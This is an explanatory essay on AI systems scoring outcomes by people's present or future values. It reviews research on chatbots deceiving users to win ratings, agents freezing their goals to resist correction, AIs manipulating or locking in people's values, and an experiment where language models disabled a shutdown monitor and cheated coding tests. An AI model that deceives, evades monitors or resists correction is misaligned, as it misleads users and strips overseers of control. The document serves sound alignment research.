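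*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows in general how a machine must serve people with different beliefs if they want a plan that can't be made better for one of them without making it worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs. The machine must evaluate each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and shift priority towards those whose beliefs better predict what it observes. If the cake turns out to be red, for example, the person who expected red now counts nine times as much as the other and gets all of it.

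This may be a good basis for a treaty or a joint venture, whose parties might otherwise refuse to cooperate. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and disagree anyway. This is less attractive when people are mistaken about medicine, because the AI would give them the herbal remedy while knowing that it rarely works. But the AI would have no reason to mislead them further, as long as it used the beliefs they held before it acted.

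The AI does have a reason to mislead people if it uses the expectations they report after it has acted. In the last column of the table, the herbal remedy beats the honest cure because the AI has convinced people that the remedy works. They still give 8 to getting well and 0 to staying ill, so their values haven't changed. If we fix people's utilities at the present but let the AI influence the probabilities, it can manipulate them through their beliefs instead of their values.

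Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. A person rates an AI's work but sees only part of it. In one example, an assistant installing software hides the error messages, so the user concludes that the installation probably worked. They show that, under their assumptions, training on such ratings favours whatever looks best to the person. If this differs from what is actually best, the AI makes its work look better than it is, sacrifices real quality to make a good impression, or both.

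*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect in simulated shopping. A chatbot could see the features of three products, and a customer, played by another language model, had to ask about them. Customers who bought nothing got a utility of 0, those whose purchase lacked the feature they needed got −1, and the others got the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they had paid. The researchers trained the chatbot, a version of the small model Llama-2-7B, on customers' ratings at the end of the conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily during training, while actual utility fell below zero. In one case, a customer needed a screen with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot claimed that two products had it when none did.

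Customers' needs never changed, so the whole gap between satisfaction and utility came from false beliefs. Liang and colleagues distinguish a person's "foresight value", the utility she expects given her beliefs after the conversation, from the utility that the AI's own model of the world predicts for her. The two use the same preferences and differ only in the probabilities. When customers rated the chatbot after learning how a purchase had turned out, satisfaction and utility rose together. The models were small, but a study with human participants also favoured this method.

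Seeing the result corrects a customer's beliefs, but she still gives her rating after the AI has influenced her. If the chatbot could change what she wanted as well as what she believed, it could get a higher rating by doing so, just as an AI that maximises final reward gains by converting Bob. Liang and colleagues leave this out because they hold preferences fixed. Hibbard's judges also see the result before they score it, but they score it by the values they had before the AI acted.

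### Present wants, short horizons and orders

People's present values include preferences about the future, so an AI that uses those values need not put the present first. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, adapts a distinction from the philosopher R. M. Hare. A now-for-now preference concerns the moment when a person has it, and a now-for-future preference concerns a later time. The paper's examples include a patient who prefers today that the doctor tell the truth at tomorrow's appointment, and someone who wants to give money to Oxfam later, even if they have become selfish by then. U_now includes both kinds of preference, so an AI that follows the rule would count the patient's and the donor's wishes, which an AI that served only now-for-now preferences would ignore.

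Using today's values also doesn't determine how far ahead the AI looks. Carroll and colleagues define a myopic objective, under which the AI takes whichever action scores best over the next step by the person's values at that moment. Suppose that by someone's present values, a vaccination scores −1 today, because it makes her arm sore, and 8 next winter. A myopic AI would advise against it, since −1 is worse than the 0 she would get by skipping it. An AI that follows the current-utility rule would recommend it, because it counts both scores, for a total of 7.

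Hibbard's design has a separate setting, γ, for how much future moments count. The AI multiplies the score of a moment n steps away by γⁿ, where γ is a number below 1, and adds up the results. A moment fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its full value if γ is 0.9, and about 95 percent if γ is 0.999. The same present people judge the outcomes in both cases. Hibbard recommends a γ close to 1 so that long-term consequences count.

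The rule also doesn't tell an AI to obey people's current orders. When Alice asks for a burger in March, her request is evidence about her March values, but those values also cover the rest of her life. Suppose they give the burger 6 points and a heart attack at sixty −1,000, and the assistant thinks giving in tonight would restart a habit that raises the chance of that heart attack by one percentage point. The added risk subtracts 10 points, more than the burger adds. An obedient assistant would order the burger, but one that followed the rule would refuse, even if it ignored everything she wanted in January.

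The refusal depends on the assistant's estimate of Alice's values, which may be wrong. If she minds a heart attack half as much as it thinks, the expected harm falls to 5 and the assistant should give her the burger. An obedient assistant would have let her correct the mistake by insisting. Under the rule, the assistant treats her insistence as more evidence about what she values, and may decide that it isn't enough to change the decision.

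## Setting the date once or moving it forward

The formula for V_now doesn't specify which day counts as "now". An AI that people launch in 2026 may still be making decisions in 2050. Under the fixed-date version of the current-utility rule, the AI goes on using the values people had on launch day for ever. Under the moving-date version, it resets the evaluation date to the present at each new decision, so in 2050 it uses the values of 2050. If U_t stands for people's values at time t, and launch day is time 0, an AI that decides at time t gives action a one of these scores:

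Fixed date: Σ P(w | a) × U_0(w)

Moving date: Σ P(w | a) × U_t(w)

The two scores are the same on launch day, and they remain the same for as long as people's values do.

A moving date seems the natural choice. A reader's reply to *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* proposed it as a "simple hack", with the example of an AI deciding whether to industrialise a primitive tribe. The AI would decide by the tribe's existing values. If it went ahead, it would make later decisions by the values of the industrialised tribe. It would still gain nothing by making people easier to please.

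Another reader asked what would stop the AI from immediately changing itself to care only about the tribe's existing values. The first reader conceded that the hack needed more work. It had worked reasonably well for a machine that answers a single question, but such a machine has only one evaluation date.

### Why the date may not keep moving

Dai's post contains a general argument for the same worry. Spelled out, it has five premises:

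1. The AI scores outcomes by the values of the people who exist at the time of decision.
2. People are born and die, so the AI will later give different scores to the same outcomes.
3. It will therefore sometimes choose an outcome later that it scores low today.
4. It can foresee this, and it can rewrite its own program.
5. It judges a rewrite as it judges any other action, by today's scores.

It follows that the AI should rewrite itself at once, so that it always uses the values of the people who exist at the moment of the rewrite. The moving date then becomes a fixed one. Dai calls the original rule time-inconsistent, meaning the AI will predictably make later choices that go against what it now prefers for that time. The argument works just as well if no one is born or dies and the same people change their minds.

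Suppose that next year an AI will choose between two plans for a town. Plan A preserves the old centre and plan B rebuilds it. People now rate A at 10 and B at 0, but the AI correctly predicts that next year they will rate A at 2 and B at 10. Today it can freeze its evaluation date, but doing so loses 1 point.

If the AI lets the date keep moving, it will choose B next year, and B is worth 0 by today's values. If it freezes the date, it will choose A, which is worth 10, but freezing loses 1, leaving 9. The AI therefore freezes the date, and would do so as long as freezing lost less than 10. It doesn't need to be certain that people will change. If the probability of the change is p, letting the date move is worth 10 × (1 − p), so the AI freezes the date whenever p is above 10 percent.

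Next year's people will regret this, because they would have given B 10 points and A only 2. But the rule leaves later values out of the score, so it gives their regret no weight in today's decision and gives the AI no reason to let them decide.

Another reader replied to Dai that only a badly programmed AI would freeze its date, because the phrase "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time. It can mean a snapshot, which applies today's scores to every future event, or the whole time-dependent function, which scores each year's events by that year's values. An AI that judges the change by the time-dependent function has no reason to freeze the date, since freezing replaces that function with a different one. In the example, letting the date move would be worth 10, because next year's people will rate B at 10, while freezing it would be worth 2 − 1 = 1.

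Dai's conclusion does depend on the snapshot reading. But an AI that scores next year's events by next year's values is maximising something like real-time reward, which gave the AI a reason to convert Bob. Suppose that a publicity campaign costing 1 point would raise next year's rating of B from 10 to 15. An AI with the time-dependent function would run the campaign, for a total of 14. An AI that used the snapshot would not, because it would still rate B at 10 and would lose a point on the campaign. So the time-dependent function brings back the incentive to influence people's values, which the current-utility rule was meant to remove.

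Several readers suggested another solution. People today already care about future people, so today's values may favour listening to them. If people today gave more than 9 points to a future in which the AI followed next year's wishes, the AI would keep moving its date forward even on the snapshot reading. The date would then keep moving only if today's people, and each later generation, were generous enough towards their successors.

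### Hibbard's scheduled redefinition

Hibbard wants the date to move forward, with the AI relearning people's values periodically, perhaps at every time step. He grants that letting an AI's utility function change may be risky, but thinks it riskier for the function to diverge badly from humanity's values. He expects people to keep trying to become richer, more intelligent and better educated, and their values to change as they do. They would then regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world by their old values. He points out that nobody today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. The list of people whose values count could also change. He suggests that those on the list at one step decide by consensus whom to recognise as human at the next, so that new kinds of beings could join.

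A result in the same book seems to stand in the way. Hibbard's Proposition 8.1 concerns an agent that chooses two things at each step: an action, and the policy it will follow from the next step on. A policy is a complete rule for choosing, so an agent that changed its utility function would also change its policy. The value of following policy π after history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′)

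where a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π selects, and γ is the weight on the future. The same utility function u appears at every step, whatever policy the agent has adopted by then. The best policy, π*, always selects the pair with the highest value, and keeps itself if there is a tie.

The proof is by contradiction. If π* switched to a different policy at some point, the new policy would have to be strictly better according to u, because π* doesn't switch when there is a tie. Then, after some later observation, the new policy would have to select a better pair than π* would. But π* selects the best pair after every observation, so this can't happen. The agent therefore never chooses to replace its policy or its utility function.

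Hibbard gave an earlier form of the proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He noted that it agrees with Schmidhuber's conclusion that a program that can rewrite itself would replace its utility function only after proving the replacement useful by the present one. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard shows only that one of the best policies leaves itself unchanged, because he assumes that the agent changes nothing without a strict gain. Their own proof shows, without this assumption, that an agent makes only harmless changes to itself if it foresees their effects and judges them by its current utility function, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

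Both proofs assume an agent that maximises one utility function throughout. An AI with a moving date isn't such an agent, since its later choices won't be the best by its present scores. The reasoning that leads Hibbard's agent not to modify itself gives this AI a reason to remove whatever makes its date move.

Hibbard replies that his proof treats redefinition as something the agent chooses because it scores well. In his design, redefinition is part of the agent's definition and happens "without regard to its optimality according to the current utility function". If the AI in the town example worked this way, it could not choose to freeze the date. The program would read people's values again next year, and the AI would choose B.

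This answer works only if the AI cannot interfere with the program that does the reading. But the program runs on a computer that is part of the world in which the AI acts. In the next chapter, Hibbard says that the AI may act to eliminate the redefinition. If its definition keeps moving the date forward while its choices assume a constant date, the AI may resolve the inconsistency by changing its definition. He would exclude actions that directly modify the program from the AI's options, but he concedes that no simple filter could catch the indirect ones, such as building another agent that operates on the first. The designers therefore have to remove the AI's motive to interfere.

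Hibbard tries to do this by having the AI learn from its own record how well each past action turned out, as judged by the values people held just before that action. The AI then learns to predict the results of the whole procedure, including the updates, so it no longer has a reason to remove the updates. But he says this design would also give the AI an incentive to modify people, so he adds a condition that denies credit to actions that raise scores in this way. He faces the same choice as Dai's readers, between an AI that assumes a constant date and so has a reason to stop it from moving, and an AI that accounts for the movement and so has a reason to change people.

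He claims only that an AI with consistent goals is less likely to change its definition. He doesn't claim to have proved that the finished design will keep its updates. Proposition 8.1 doesn't cover that design, because the AI can only approximate the calculations and other things in the world can alter it.

### Planning for a new goal or ignoring it

It is also possible to keep today's scores and change what the AI assumes about its own later choices. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyses this option for agents whose reward function can change while they work. Its name for Schmidhuber's proposal is current-reward-function optimisation. If S_t is the state of the world at step t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that step, an ordinary agent at step k maximises the first of these sums, and a current-reward-function agent maximises the second:

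Ordinary agent: Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

Current-reward-function agent: Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

Both sums run over the steps after k. The second sum is a moving-date rule, because k advances with each decision. As a result, the agent may contradict itself by spending several steps pushing rocks into place and then, after its reward function changes, pushing them out again to make room for diamonds.

An agent of this kind can plan for the coming change in its reward function, predicting that its later actions will serve later reward functions. Or it can ignore the change and choose each action as though its present reward function would govern all its later actions too. Either way, it judges the future by its present reward function, and the only difference is in what it expects itself to do.

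The paper compares them in a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the reward function mistakenly starts out giving 1 point for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two other tiles, which switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between 1 and −1.

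- An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to 1, then collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- A current-reward-function agent that plans for changes avoids the user and the two tiles, and collects rocks.
- One that ignores changes makes no effort to avoid the user and leaves the two tiles alone. The user corrects its reward function, and it collects diamonds.

The last agent ends up doing what the designers intended, but its objective gives it no reason to consult the user. It accepts the correction because it sees no reason to put effort into avoiding it.

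In the town example, an AI that ignores the coming change assumes it will choose A next year whether or not it freezes the date. On that assumption, freezing only loses it a point. The table compares this AI with the two discussed earlier.

| How the AI scores next year's plan | Leave the date moving | Freeze the date | Today's decision | Plan chosen next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's values, planning for the change | 0 | 9 | Freeze | A |
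| Today's values, ignoring the change | 10 | 9 | Leave it moving | B |
| Next year's values | 10 | 1 | Leave it moving | B |

The AI in the middle row lets its date keep moving because it is wrong about how it will act later. It expects an outcome worth 10 by today's values and gets one worth 0. The same error can also lead to waste. If the AI could give up 3 points today for materials that would raise A's score by 5 but be useless for B, it would do so and then build B.

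Its willingness to leave the date alone is also fragile. If freezing the date didn't lower the score, both options would score 10, and the AI might do either. If freezing raised the score by a point, it would freeze. Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification gives a plan the same value whatever modification the plan includes, so it may damage itself by accident. An agent that plans for those effects protects itself from accidents, but it also resists correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* leaves the designer to decide whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting users change it.

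Designers might also make this choice without noticing, because their training method may determine it. The same paper suggests that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions an agent actually takes, may naturally produce agents that plan for changes. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at every later step, may naturally produce agents that ignore them.

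An agent that plans for changes has no reason to touch its reward function except to preserve it, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect it, the agent might alter it to convince them that it would cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it in order to learn something from the user's reaction.
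- The reward function scores only states of the world, and not which reward function the agent has.

An agent that ignores changes needs only the first and third assumptions to have no reason to influence its reward function at all.

These assumptions are less likely to hold when the reward function represents human values. An AI might keep its stored copy of those values private, but the values themselves affect the world directly because people act on them. The third assumption fails if people care whether the AI will go on listening to them. In the town example, this happens when today's people give more than 9 points to letting next year's people decide.

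### What later people can still correct

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lists three reasons people might want to change an AI's goal. They may have specified it wrongly, the AI may have learned it wrongly, or they may have come to want something else. An AI with a fixed date would respond differently in each case.

An AI with a fixed date would welcome correction of what it had learned wrongly about people's values. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that people on that date rate A at 10 and B at 0, and gives a 20 percent chance to the reverse. If it has to guess, it chooses A and expects 8 points. It would expect 10 if it could find out for certain, so the information is worth up to 2 points to it. The AI can therefore keep revising its estimate of those values while the date stays fixed. Hibbard notes that averaging several candidate utility functions, weighted by how probable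 each is given the evidence so far, gives a single utility function that need never change.

If the date is fixed at 2026, the AI would ignore a real change of mind. It would also have trouble recognizing the corrections it ought to accept, because people who ask for a change in 2050 may mean that it misread the values of 2026, or they may simply have different values. The second explanation becomes more plausible as time passes, and eventually nobody will be alive who remembers the values of 2026.

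The AI would also protect mistakes in its specification. If its designers had chosen the wrong group of people, or a faulty method of reading their values, it would judge any proposed repair by the faulty goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that plans for the effects of changes to its utility function will resist having a badly specified one replaced. If the designers had built the AI to learn by repeatedly replacing its utility function, it would prefer to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

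In *Updating Utility Functions*, Skalse and Shovelain describe the problem with a distinction from the philosophy of language. Someone who wants to meet the mayor may want to meet a particular person who happens to be mayor (the de re reading, from the Latin for "about the thing") or whoever is mayor at the time (the de dicto reading, "about what is said"). Suppose an AI with utility function U1 is considering a plan that would lead to outcome O, in which it would have utility function U2. It can score the plan de re, as U1(O), or de dicto, as U2(O). An AI that uses U1(O) will resist changes to its utility function, while one that uses U2(O) will replace its function with one that is easier to satisfy.

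"Do what people value" is ambiguous in the same way. A fixed-date AI follows the de re reading and pursues the particular things that people valued on that date. An AI that maximises later satisfaction follows the de dicto reading. A moving-date AI follows the de re reading in each decision, but its designers hope that over many decisions it will keep up with whatever people come to value. An AI that looks far enough ahead can prevent this by permanently fixing the date at its first decision.

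Skalse and Shovelain suggest giving the AI a fixed target that takes time to discover. They imagine a process that produces a series of utility functions, each an improvement on the one before. For instance, a group of simulated human brains could spend years working out what people want, then pass their best guess and their notes to the next group. If the series approaches a limit, the AI can aim at that limit. It doesn't have to run the process, because it can estimate the limit by other means. It would seek out better estimates and resist only changes that led it away from the limit.

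This could help an AI that begins with a poor understanding of human values, but it doesn't clearly help when the values themselves change. The process must contain from the start all the information needed to determine its limit, because if it could gather more, perhaps through a survey, the AI might influence the answers. There may also be no limit, and Hibbard doubts that a utility function that follows an evolving humanity would ever settle.

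Hudson instead tries to make an AI accept updates whatever its goal is. An AI is corrigible here if its goal gives it no reason to avoid updates that people send through designated channels. Obvious ways of achieving this can backfire. In one example, an agent on its way to a target has to cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and it can disable the requests by detouring to a button. If the designers forbid it to refuse requests, it goes to the button first. If they reward it for accepting requests, it goes back and forth over the tile to trigger more of them.

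Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns an existing goal into a new one in three steps. First, it lets the AI refuse any update at no cost, so that the AI has no reason to spend anything on preventing updates. Next, it gives each action the long-run score that the AI predicts the action would earn under the original goal if it refused updates, whether or not it really refuses them. Finally, it adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting. The reward for an action is then

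R_C = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if the AI accepts updates

where Q is the predicted long-run score. The AI compares only the rewards for its present action, since the long-run consequences are already included in Q.

In the town example, an AI that could refuse updates freely would keep today's values without freezing anything, and would choose A. The predicted score would therefore be 10 for carrying on as normal and 9 for freezing the date. With the bonus, carrying on and accepting updates scores 10 + δ, and freezing the date scores at most 9 + δ. The AI carries on, accepts next year's values when people send them, and builds B. It acts as though its present goal will last, like the AI that ignores future changes, but it only has to predict correctly what would happen if it refused, not believe anything false.

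Hudson proves that the transformed AI does as well by the original goal as the original AI would, up to the first request for an update. The proof assumes that the score under the original goal doesn't depend directly on which goal the AI has. It also assumes that the same action has the same results whatever the AI's goal is, which resembles the assumption that a reward function is private. The transformed AI shares a weakness with agents that ignore change. If removing the update channel added a point in the town example, the AI would score 11 + δ by removing it, and so would remove it. Hudson therefore advises designers to make sure that any disruption of the channel lowers the AI's score at least a little.

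A further version of the transformation penalises actions by which the AI would create new agents without this property, but someone has to know which actions those are. Hibbard's worry about an AI that builds another agent to operate on it therefore remains.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. The models had coding tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt gave them the goal of passing the tests and told them that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 percent of the time. When it gave them the transformed version of the same goal, they disabled it 1 percent of the time. They still cheated in about 92 percent of cases, so the new goal made them accept being shut down but did not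 make them behave better beforehand. Because the goal was given in a prompt, the experiment shows that the models can follow such a goal when it is described to them, but not that training would instil it.

Hudson distinguishes this work from that of Carroll and colleagues, who ask which date's preferences an AI should follow. The transformation only ensures that an AI has no reason to avoid a new answer to that question, and does not check the answer itself. Whoever controls the channel could use it to replace a goal that benefits everyone with one that serves a few, so Hudson wants limits on who may send updates and which changes they may make.

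## Reasons the AI still has to shape people's values

An AI that follows the current-utility rule gains nothing from the extra satisfaction of people it has changed, because it ignores the scores they would give. But its own score depends on what happens in the world, which is affected by what people value. Carroll and colleagues conclude that an AI serving someone's initial wants can still have an incentive to influence that person's later ones.

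### People act on their values

In the town example, people now rate preserving the old centre (plan A) at 10 and rebuilding it (plan B) at 0, but next year they will prefer B. Suppose the AI has fixed its evaluation date, so it will go on preferring A. The townspeople can still vote, protest or switch the AI off. If there is a 50 percent chance that they will get B built despite the AI, leaving them alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. A campaign that keeps them attached to the old centre secures A but lowers the value by 1 point, leaving 9. The AI therefore runs the campaign, and it would do so whenever the chance of people getting B built was above 10 percent.

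The campaign is meant to stop people from getting in the way, and it doesn't make anyone easier to please. If the AI could build A whatever the townspeople did, it would have no reason to campaign. But it does have a reason to acquire that power, because taking away people's ability to stop it would raise the value of leaving their opinions alone from 5 to 10.

Carroll and colleagues describe a smaller case, based on the computer game Overcooked, in which a robot and a person make soup together. The person can put onions into pots or carry plates of finished soup to the counter. Besides the game's own points, she gets θ points of enjoyment for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate, where θ is a number from 0 to 1. Doing either task makes her enjoy it more. Each onion moves θ halfway towards 1, and each plate moves it halfway towards 0.

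Suppose she starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates. She passes the onions and could, with almost no effort, help the team by dropping one into a pot on her way back. But this would move θ to 0.5, and she would then want to spend more time on onions, which she doesn't enjoy at all under her original preferences. A robot that maximises initial reward therefore has a reason to block her way to the pot. If it does, she never tries the task and never finds out that she could like it.

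In both cases the AI has a reason to prevent people from changing their minds because they would then behave differently, so human values don't fit the assumption that a reward function is private. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to control something only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to its score. Scoring the future by the present reward function removes the direct path from a later reward function to the score. The remaining path runs through the agent's own later actions, and an agent that ignores coming changes to its goal disregards that path too.

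Human values add a path that neither method removes:

AI's action → people's values → people's actions → state of the world → score by today's values

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) points out that work on reward tampering often assumes that no such path runs directly from a reward function to the rest of the world.

The same path can give the AI an incentive to make people more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues mention the worry that recommender systems may do this to their users instead of catering to their tastes. An AI that follows the current-utility rule can still have this incentive. Suppose people today rate a future town without traffic jams at 10 and one with jams at 0, and don't care whether its residents drive or take trains. The AI must build roads or railways now, and the next generation is equally likely to favour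 either. If a mismatch between what is built and what residents favour causes jams, building either one has an expected value of 5, while building railways and bringing up the town's children to love trains has an expected value of nearly 10.

### When the best outcome requires changed people

An AI may also have to change people to give them what they want now. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and would score each step of it at −10.

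Suppose that Derek now gives 5 to each step of life as a poet and 0 to each step of his present life. An AI that scores by these values encourages him to write and never stops. After his values change, Derek gives −10 to each step as a poet. Over ten of these steps, the AI counts 50 points, while Derek would count −100. If he gave each step −1,000 instead, the AI would still count 50 and behave in the same way. Carroll and colleagues conclude that scoring by initial values can be arbitrarily bad by the values a person later lives with. We can see the problem without comparing the scores of Derek's two selves, because the later Derek would rather stop and nothing in the AI's objective limits how much he may mind carrying on.

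Under real-time reward, the AI had a reason to convert Bob, but it leaves Derek alone because his later unhappiness counts against making him a poet. Moving the evaluation date also helps a little. If the AI resets the date at every step and chooses each action as though its present goal would last, it encourages Derek until he becomes unhappy and then stops, but it still leads him into a life he will dislike.

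Derek's values change as a by-product of the life he wanted, but an AI can also change someone's values as a means to an end. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can persuade him to aim for three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. Under his original values, this scores 0, the best possible result, compared with −1 for the single unit he used to drink. Under his new values, the same two units score −5, because he is falling short of his target and worrying about it. Carroll and colleagues call the example somewhat implausible, but people do exaggerate dangers to get others to take moderate precautions.

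Planning further ahead doesn't solve this problem, although it helps under real-time reward. In the paper's example, a user who is not yet disillusioned rates clickbait above ordinary news. An AI that scores every step by those values never counts the lower scores the same user would give later, so it keeps serving clickbait however far ahead it plans.

### Keeping people as the AI finds them

Scoring by initial values protects Bob from conspiracy material only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts out as a believer, the AI shows him the material at every step, which keeps him a believer. If he loses his belief for some other reason, he will want the AI to stop, but it will keep showing him the material until he believes again.

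Unlike in the town example, Bob doesn't threaten any plan of the AI's. Seeing the material is good by his starting values, and it also maintains those values. Carroll and colleagues call the result "reward lock-in". They adapt the term from "value lock-in", in which advanced AI entrenches the values of a whole society, and apply it to one person whom an AI unnaturally keeps in a particular state of mind.

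An AI can entrench a person's values at the wrong moment, even when nobody would call those values bad. Diana's AI personal trainer would never nudge her to exercise if it had learned her values on an evening when she was tired. If it had learned them the next morning, when she was energised, it would always nudge her, even when she was exhausted on the couch.

Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot for a user called Charlie. Its developers first model what he currently values, then train the chatbot in simulated conversations to maximize its long-term score under that model. If Charlie approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot is likely to encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A friend or a human therapist might also go along with him for a while but could notice when he began to have doubts, whereas the chatbot's training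 rewards it for keeping to his original view.

Developers could build something like Charlie's chatbot by asking users what they want and then training a language model over long simulated conversations. Common training methods already treat preferences as fixed. Keswani and colleagues note that developers who train on human feedback usually build the reward model from a static dataset and leave it unchanged while the AI learns to score well. They add that direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model, also assumes that preferences stay the same.

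Relearning people's values from time to time may not be enough, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a person whom an AI has locked in may ask to stay as he is. Suppose Bob has a 1 percent chance of losing his belief on any given day, and the AI restores it the next day. If the developers ask him about his values once a month, they will find him sceptical about once in a hundred times, or once every eight years. The rest of the time, he will sincerely tell them that he wants more conspiracy material. An AI that foresaw these checks would also have a reason to strengthen his belief before each one.

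Relearning works better when people change for reasons that the AI can't easily counteract. If Charlie's friends convinced him that his way of thinking was harming him, the chatbot would keep working against his friends until a new reading detected the change, and then it would start to help. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related criticism that personalised assistants target the preferences they currently infer and so don't allow for changes in the user or in society. If the assistant has also been shaping those preferences, a new reading partly measures the assistant's own influence.

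### Changes that have no price

An AI can change people's values without having any reason to. Suppose it is choosing between two layouts for a news service. Judged by people's present values (U_now), the first scores 8.0 and the second scores 8.1 because it loads slightly faster. Over ten years, the second would also make millions of readers less patient with long arguments. If U_now gives no weight to patience, the AI chooses the second layout for its 0.1-point advantage.

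Carroll and colleagues define influence broadly enough to include such side effects. They give the example of an AI whose only goal is to act as randomly as possible. That goal has nothing to do with what anyone values, but the AI's random behaviour might still change people in a systematic way. Other researchers would call this an accident and reserve the word "incentive" for cases where the AI scores higher because of the change.

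Whether an AI's accidental influence on people's values matters depends on how easily those values change when no one is trying to change them. Farquhar and colleagues call something manipulable if deliberate action can easily harm it, and stable if side effects are unlikely to harm it. A puzzle box can be both, because it opens easily if you press the right places but stays shut if you use it as a mallet. If people's values are similarly stable, removing the AI's reasons for influencing them may be enough to protect them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while many others try to sway them. But they say nobody knows how to prove that a system is stable. Carroll and colleagues interpret their own simulation of a recommender system as evidence that many real settings are not stable.

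U_now does penalize some side effects. If less patient readers elected worse governments, and people today cared about that, the AI would count it against the second layout, provided it foresaw the connection. The remaining changes have no foreseen effect on anything U_now includes. People really don't mind some of these changes, but they would mind others that nobody has asked them about, and an AI that knows only what it has learned can't tell which are which.

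An AI that talks to people every day will affect what they want, so it can't realistically avoid all influence. Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. An AI therefore needs some way to distinguish good influence from bad, and the current-utility rule provides one only if people's current values already distinguish the two.

### Counting preferences about one's own values

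A defender of the rule can reply that people today care about what kind of people they will become and how they will get there. Most would object to a campaign designed to stop them from changing their minds. U_now scores whole histories of the world, which cover what people think and why, so a complete U_now would include these objections.

The formula for initial reward leaves them out. It contains R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which scores what the AI does and what happens in the world, but not how the person's state of mind changes. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting the function score changes in the person too:

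R_{θ_0}(s_t, θ_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1})

In this version, a person's present self can give a low score to a step in which she loses her patience or becomes anxious, even if nothing else about the step is different.

This deals best with side effects. If readers today would mind becoming even a fifth of a point less patient, the AI chooses the slower layout. It also protects the man who wanted to drink more water, as long as he dislikes constant anxiety more than drinking too little. But it can't help with changes that people have never thought about. And once U_now rewards patience, the AI has a reason to make people patient by any means U_now doesn't penalise. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to avoid this. They would rather an AI have no systematic incentive to manipulate people's preferences than have an incentive to give people the "right" ones.

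In the town example, the reply lowers the campaign's value but doesn't rule it out. If people's dislike of manipulation subtracts x points, the campaign is worth 9 − x, and the AI leaves people alone only if x is above 4. If A were worth 100 instead of 10, x would have to be above 49. A fixed dislike of manipulation therefore protects people less as the stakes rise. A penalty large enough to work at any stakes would stop the AI from doing almost anything, since nearly every action has some chance of changing someone's mind.

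Derek's case depends on what exactly he wants. Parfit observes that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if he will still feel like it then. Others are not, such as Parfit's wish that Venice never be destroyed, which also covers the time after his death. Derek accepts that poetry may make him unhappy, but he may not want to keep writing after he stops caring about it. If he doesn't, pushing him to continue adds nothing to a complete U_now. If he does, an AI maximizing it would still make him a poet and keep him one, and anyone who objects must appeal to something other than his present values.

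Conditional desires also bring back a reason for the AI to influence people. Suppose the AI gives a score of 5 to an evening when the man wants to swim and does. It also needs a score for an evening when he no longer wants to swim. If that score is below 5, the AI gains by keeping him interested in swimming, and if it is above 5, the AI gains by making him lose interest. Only a score of exactly 5 gives it no reason to do either.

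The reply is weakest against entrenchment, because people's preferences about their values may be part of what is wrong with them. It can help Charlie if he approves of his unhealthy thoughts but also wants to get better. The economist David George, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, argues that people's wants usually change while their preferences about those wants stay the same. Where this is true, the AI can use the more settled preferences as a guide. But some people reject their future values in advance. Parfit quotes Thomas Nagel's example of a man who now values risk and strong emotions and expects to value security and status in twenty years. He may treat both sets of values as sources of reasons, or he may be so sure that the later ones are worthless that he gives them no weight. In the second case, he might well want an AI to stop him from acquiring them.

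Bob the believer wants the AI to show him conspiracy material even if he stops believing in it, so a more complete account of his present values would give the AI another reason to bring him back to his old beliefs.

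## Telling changes the AI causes from changes people would make anyway

An AI with a moving evaluation date can benefit from changing people's values, while one with a fixed date ignores even the changes people make by themselves for good reasons. Several researchers have looked for a rule that lets the AI follow people's own changes of mind without gaining from changes it causes. To apply such a rule, the AI has to compare people's current values with a baseline, such as the values they held before it acted or the values they would hold now if it had done nothing.

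### Comparing people before and after an action

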